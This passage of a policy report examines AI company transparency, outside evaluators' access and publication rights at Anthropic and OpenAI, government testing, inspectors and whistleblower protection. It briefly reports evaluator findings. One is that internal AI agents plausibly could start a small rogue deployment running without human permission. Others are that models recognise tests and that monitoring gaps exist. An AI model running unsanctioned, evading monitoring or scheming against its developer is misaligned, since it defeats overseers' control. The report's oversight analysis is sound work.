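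Developers don't routinely track many of the features that oversight depends on, and UK AISI warns that some loss of these features could therefore go unnoticed. A company could then honestly report that its monitoring had found nothing, without realising that the monitoring had become less effective. Regular sabotage tests of the kind Chan and colleagues propose could reveal this decline. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers track and report changes in these features, which would at least show outsiders when to trust a reassuring result less.

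In other cases someone in the company knows something that the people in charge don't, as happened at OpenAI with the agents' message board. An internal audit team that reports to the board of directors could help here. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) sets out the options. A company could hire its own auditors, bring in outside specialists to assist them, or outsource the whole job, and the audits could be annual or continuous. The auditors could read policies and internal reports and interview staff. They could find a warning that never reached senior managers, but they couldn't measure something for which no method exists.

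### The companies' case for secrecy

Companies have four main reasons to keep information private. Rivals could copy their methods, attackers could learn how to get past their defences, criminals could learn how to misuse a model, and news of rapid progress could push competitors to race. In each case a company could publish later, publish a summary, or tell only a regulator or evaluator.

| Reason | Publish later | Publish a summary | Disclose in confidence |
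|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Works once rivals have moved on | Works if someone else sets the minimum detail | Works if the recipient can protect the secret |
| Security | Works for flaws that the company can fix | Works: say who tested the defences and whether they held | Works, on the same condition |
| Misuse | Rarely works, since dangerous methods stay dangerous | Usually works: give the result without the method | Works, on the same condition |
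| Racing | Works partly, as old figures matter less to rivals | Works partly, with rounded figures | Works best, but the public learns nothing |

Trade secrets are a real concern, because a rival might be able to copy an expensive training method from a short description. xAI has made the strongest public version of this argument. In 2025 it sued to block AB 2013, claiming that the law forces it to reveal trade secrets, in breach of the Fifth Amendment, and compels it to speak, in breach of the First. It also argues that the law doesn't explain how consumers would use the information, so competitors benefit instead. Shen and colleagues see the same gap between the law's aims and its requirements. But rivals are unlikely to learn much from notices as vague as OpenAI's, even if experts can learn more from them than ordinary customers can.

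Shen and colleagues also suggest that more openness about data could help new companies compete. That would benefit customers, but the added competition could hurt established companies.

Trade secrets lose value with time, so delayed disclosure is often a fair compromise. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size in 2023 partly because of competition, but a rival would gain little from that figure now. Delay helps less when the company's real concern is a lawsuit over its data, because the information may still be useful to a copyright holder years later. A company may have good reason to fear such a lawsuit, but that fear is a weaker reason for secrecy than protecting an invention.

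A company's account of a security flaw it has already fixed can help others defend themselves. Some details about how a company protects its model weights may never be safe to publish, but the company can still disclose that an outside team tried to steal the weights and whether the team succeeded.

A company that tests a model for misuse can report that the model gives significant help with a dangerous task without publishing the prompts or answers. Criminals could still use that result to choose which model to try. If the model is already on sale, though, they can test it themselves, and customers and governments also need to know the result.

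The racing argument is the hardest to judge because secrecy could also fuel a race. Rivals might hear rumours and assume the worst, much as customers do in Milgrom's model. Rounded or delayed figures would reduce the guesswork, but they would be more useful for a yearly debate about legislation than for a decision about a model still in training.

Confidential disclosure to a regulator resolves most of these objections, but it suits only facts that the regulator can act on alone, because voters, customers and other companies can't act on information they never see.

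When a company says information must stay secret, anyone can ask who would misuse it and whether releasing it later, in less detail or confidentially would prevent that. If so, the company should be willing to release it that way. A company that refuses all three options should have to explain what harm would remain.

### Matching causes to remedies

| Why the gap persists | Remedy | What the remedy leaves open |
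|---|---|---|
| Speaking costs the company more than silence | A legal duty, with penalties larger than the savings from silence | Companies may comply with vague statements |
| Nobody can check the claim | Access for an outside assessor | Whatever the company keeps from the assessor |
| Readers don't notice silence | A standard form that separates "not measured" from "measured but withheld" | The withheld answers themselves |
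| The company picks its best results | A list of required tests, fixed before the results are known | Dangers that the tests don't cover |
| The company has never measured it | A duty to test as well as to report | Questions that no current test can answer |
| Staff know but senior managers don't | An internal audit team that reports to the board | Facts that nobody in the company knows |
| The harm falls on others and costs the company nothing | Fines, or a duty to report effects on other people | Harms that nobody detects |
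| The law asks for the wrong fact | Start from the decision and require the least information that would inform it | Decisions that nobody foresaw |
| Nobody enforces the law | One responsible agency with enough staff and serious penalties | False statements that even experts can't detect |
| There is too much to review | Put the highest risks first, and fund specialists to interpret the rest | Whatever nobody reviews |
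| Models recognise tests, or monitoring gets weaker | Track and report how well oversight works, and develop new methods | A decline that the tracking misses |
| The company sets and marks its own tests | An outside body that sets the tests and can act on the results | Abilities that its tests fail to bring out |
| Publishing would do real harm | Delay, a summary or confidential disclosure, depending on the harm | The public's need for details before a decision |

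## Checking company claims through outside access

When a company lets outsiders test its models or read its files, its claims can move from "stated" to "checked". The higher grade doesn't mean the outsiders agreed with the company.

For example, Anthropic assessed the danger of its models automating AI research in its February 2026 risk report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists private evidence its reviewers considered, including five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR, which had also published an original review, expected Anthropic to change its public report along the lines described in the updated one. An outside review can therefore correct a claim as well as test it. A map should record the reviewer's verdict beside the grade, because disputed and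 confirmed claims both count as "checked".

Reviews of internal monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 found gaps at both companies. OpenAI says it has fixed the gaps that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The gaps therefore count as "checked" and the repairs only as "stated".

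### What to ask about a review

Anyone relying on an outside review should ask who chose and paid the reviewer, what the reviewer could see and for how long, who decided what to publish, and whether the report marks what the company removed.

METR is funded mainly by donations. It takes no funding from AI companies and refuses gifts from frontier companies' employees, though it uses significant amounts of free computing credit from the companies. Reviewers can depend on companies for access as well as money. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

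Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) find in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it. A reviewer who can only send questions to a finished model may learn what it can do, but needs training records and conversations with staff to learn why it behaves as it does.

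In some arrangements, the company decides which outside findings to publish. In a 2025 Future of Life Institute survey, OpenAI said it reports testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". Readers can't tell whether a tester found nothing else or OpenAI considered the rest irrelevant. Unmarked redactions cause the same problem in reports that outside reviewers write.

Four recent reviews differ most in their publication terms. The table draws on METR's summary of its Frontier Risk Report, CNA, Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

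| Question | METR at Anthropic (announced October 2026) | Apollo Research at OpenAI (agreed November 2026) | METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI (July–August 2026) | METR's Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What can the reviewers see? | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; approved staff | Internal code and documents; some technical staff | Four companies' best internal models and private information about them |
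| How much time do they have? | Six people, since October | Six people for four months | Two people for three weeks | A one-month assessment window |
| Who decides what to publish? | METR, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Apollo, but OpenAI can request redactions of confidential evidence | The reviewers agreed to publish only a broad summary | METR, but each company approved the use of its private information |
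| Can readers learn about redactions? | Yes; METR can dispute them publicly | Yes; Apollo can explain their effect | No; the reviewers couldn't disclose them independently | Only if METR considered them highly relevant |

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

The six METR employees at Anthropic have company computers and desks, and Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on risk. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the company withholds details of model architecture because evaluators may also work for its rivals, but says it will generally try to share them when the stakes justify it.

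Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's material. This fits METR's general practice of restricting its most sensitive information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to it by codename (METR, 2026). The restriction reduces the risk of leaks, but it also leaves few colleagues able to check the evidence for mistakes.

Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. The company is developing three tiers of access, and METR is in the highest. SecureBio, a nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It is in the lowest tier and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anyone who reads that "independent evaluators" have examined Anthropic should therefore check which tier they were in.

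OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access". In November the company signed agreements with four organisations, on narrower terms:

- **Apollo Research** will examine whether models could secretly work against their developer and whether OpenAI would notice. It plans two reports.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. METR had proposed a broader survey, and the two have yet to agree on the scope of a second assessment.
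- **Transluce** will spend six weeks studying the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- **Goodfire** will analyse models' internal computations during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings.

Zvi considers all four credible, but notes a report that OpenAI, which Goodfire is assessing, had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but readers should still know about OpenAI's reported interest.

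Apollo's work at OpenAI depends heavily on access to staff, which its terms limit. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest others, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

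Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team often ignores alerts. If OpenAI won't confirm this and Apollo can't find records that prove it, the claim stays out of the report. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions, so a careful reader would at least know that a gap exists. Requiring confirmation is a reasonable defence against rumours, but an engineer who can't speak to Apollo without OpenAI knowing may not mention the alerts at all.

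In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, also objects that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

More importantly, Zvi points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. A map's entry on that question will therefore stay at "stated" even if every assessment goes well.

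### The negotiations over publication

These terms came out of a dispute that the companies had not made public. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), published on 13 October, cited two people familiar with the talks, who said Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because findings could reveal trade secrets. A month earlier, Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence".

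The companies also feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. One of the two people said possible safeguards included having company staff observe the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. But the second rule would make it harder to compare companies, and few organisations have the skills to do these evaluations.

Anthropic replied that Reuters' account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

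The sources and the companies may both be right, because the talks were moving quickly. The sources said both companies wanted strict editorial control as late as 5 October, but that Anthropic's position seemed to have changed by 8 October. In the terms it announced on 15 October, Anthropic gave METR the freedom Amodei had promised and kept approval rights over evaluators in the lowest tier. Reuters also saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. The contract is stronger evidence than the unnamed sources, but Reuters did not report which company had signed it or how often companies refuse consent.

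More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter from evaluators that sets minimum conditions, including independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leading AI executives signed in September, lists independent evaluation as one of its four safety measures but doesn't explain how it should work. Without a common standard, each evaluator must negotiate its own terms, and the company can choose a less demanding one.

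### What the Frontier Risk Report made public

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, is the best example of outside access to several companies at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited written reasoning. The companies also shared private information about how they used and monitored AI and how fast it was improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then approved what METR could disclose from it.

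METR assessed the risk of a "rogue deployment", a group of AI agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that in February and March the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but couldn't have made it highly robust against attempts to find and shut it down. A system card covers one product at release, so none could have supported this conclusion about four companies' internal models and safeguards. According to METR (2026), the depth of its access let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects needed.

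The public also learned more about AI's role inside the companies. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, from secureainow, says Google reported that AI assisted with "almost all work that involves writing code", and that METR knew of no company that strictly required human oversight of agents' actions. Agents often had permissions comparable to those of human employees. Statements like Google's are too vague to show how much work AI does, but they do show that its use isn't limited to a few enthusiasts.

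METR discloses that companies could redact or anonymise any private information about themselves in its report, and that it noted a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It says the companies removed several interesting details that supported its main claims, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between them. Readers therefore can't use the report to decide which of the four has the best safeguards.

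Any company could also have left the pilot without public notice before approving the use of its information. All four stayed, but if a company with bad results had withdrawn, readers might never have known that it had taken part. METR offered this option partly to keep good relations with the companies, and for similar reasons it pushed back only on fairly important redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

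METR stands by its conclusions, and its openness about these pressures makes the report more credible. The main finding deserves the grade "checked" for March 2026, but that grade no longer applies, because METR expected agents to become better at sustaining a rogue deployment within months. It planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

### Why deeper access can leave the public behind

The more an evaluator sees, the more of the evidence the company will consider secret. Deeper access therefore tends to come with tighter limits on publication, so an evaluator can learn things that the public still doesn't know.

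After three weeks inside OpenAI, METR and Redwood gave the company a 61-page report on its monitoring and gave the public a broad summary. A detailed account could have helped an AI agent or an intruder evade the monitoring, so giving the public less detail is partly justified. But the reviewers couldn't reveal on their own authority what OpenAI had redacted. That restriction is harder to defend, since knowing only that something is missing seldom helps an attacker.

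METR's autumn study of Anthropic shows the drawback more clearly. METR reported seeing no evidence of a significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months. This matters to anyone planning legislation, but Zvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. Infobae reports that METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the study and had little confidence in the conclusion. Outsiders can't see which arguments changed its mind, and METR acknowledges that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

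On the map, the public's entry is "checked" for METR's conclusion, with a note that the evidence is confidential, and "none" for the bottleneck analysis itself. A second evaluator with the same access could study the evidence and publish its own conclusion, which would reduce the need to trust METR without making the evidence public.

The trade-off between access and freedom to publish is not fixed. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that in 2023, METR's early work with GPT-4 and Claude was covered by non-disclosure agreements and gave it no right to share its findings outside the companies. METR now has much deeper access to Anthropic and can publish without a veto. In Anthropic's three tiers, the evaluators who see the most also have the strongest publication rights. Trust and public pressure can therefore improve both access and freedom to publish, although evaluators have gained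 more freedom to publish their conclusions than their evidence.

### Government testing

Government testers can work with classified information about weapons and cyberattacks that a nonprofit may not be allowed to see. They have sometimes published detailed results. In November 2024 the US and UK AI safety institutes released their first joint evaluation, which tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that the model completed 90% of non-expert hacking tasks and 36% of apprentice-level ones. The testers also got past its safeguards and obtained answers it should have refused to give. Anyone could compare these results with Anthropic's own account.

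American testing has since become less open. In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking developers to submit models for voluntary review up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The order also told several agencies, including the National Security Agency, to develop a classified process for measuring what the models can do (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). By late July the White House had shared draft standards with the leading companies but not with the public (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

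It makes sense to keep test questions about weapons secret, because they could help criminals and would stop being useful once models had trained on them. There is less reason to withhold the standards a model has to meet or whether it met them. Whitford (2026), in *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US*, reports that technology companies as well as policy groups were worried about the lack of transparency.

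When a government tests a model and publishes nothing, the regulator's entry on the map changes to "checked" but the public's entry does not change. The model's release after such a review is therefore weak evidence that it is safe.

### Inspectors who answer to the state

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, though it admits that the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that METR works inside Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it, whereas a bank can't choose its examiners or ask them to leave. Operators of American nuclear plants can't choose or dismiss the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors either.

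Banks and nuclear operators fund much of their own supervision through fees, but the inspectors answer to the state. Who appoints and removes an inspector therefore seems to matter more than who pays. A state inspector can also act on a bad finding, such as by ordering a plant to fix a fault, whereas METR can only publish it.

Scale is another difference. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell points out that large banks get teams of examiners who draw on decades of established practice. He expects six people at Anthropic to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. Krell is outside the project and this is only his prediction, but it gives readers a reason to ask what share of the relevant records the team managed to review.

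Government inspectors don't always publish what they find. In the United States, bank examination reports are confidential by law, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes most of its inspection reports. A law that put government inspectors inside AI companies would therefore need to specify what they must publish.

Several American proposals would make outside review less dependent on a company's goodwill. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, would require frontier developers to submit to review by independent verification organisations, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The draft it was based on called for audits twice a year. The Trump administration has also considered a watchdog modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the American brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, which the government supervises.

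A lawsuit can also force a company to hand over documents that it would never show an invited evaluator. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November and that the state's attorney general alleged 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", though that number is still an allegation.

### Whistleblowers

Unlike evaluators, employees who speak up aren't chosen by the company. The main American protection written for AI company staff is still in California's SB 53, and it covers only certain safety staff. It doesn't cover reports to outside evaluators, so an employee who gives METR information without permission can't rely on it.

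A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job, if they report security weaknesses, violations of federal law or a company's failure to deal with a specific danger to public safety. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

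The limits of the current protection began to matter in practice on 1 October 2026, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports his account that OpenAI told him it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni says the company told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations.

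OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. In a statement carried by Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns and said its investigation had found a breach beyond what the researchers' open letter described. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that the inquiry began after a September article revealed design details of Astra, then a new model. Security staff asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones and show their Signal messages.

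Both sides agree that the dismissals followed a dispute about sharing information, but the public can't judge who is right because OpenAI hasn't said exactly what the researchers shared or with whom. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, an employee who sees a colleague lose a job after working with METR may answer the next evaluator's questions more cautiously.

Staff disclosures have established that unreleased models exist and that many employees are worried about them. According to Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Wang wrote that she and 1,385 others had signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development. She guessed that the signers made up 8% to 10% of frontier companies' staff. A petition can show how widespread a concern is, but not whether a particular model is dangerous or a particular safeguard works.

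An employee's account can be most useful as a lead. If an employee reports that a safety test went badly, a regulator or evaluator can ask for the results of that specific test. Such a request is much harder for a company to deflect than a general one for safety results.
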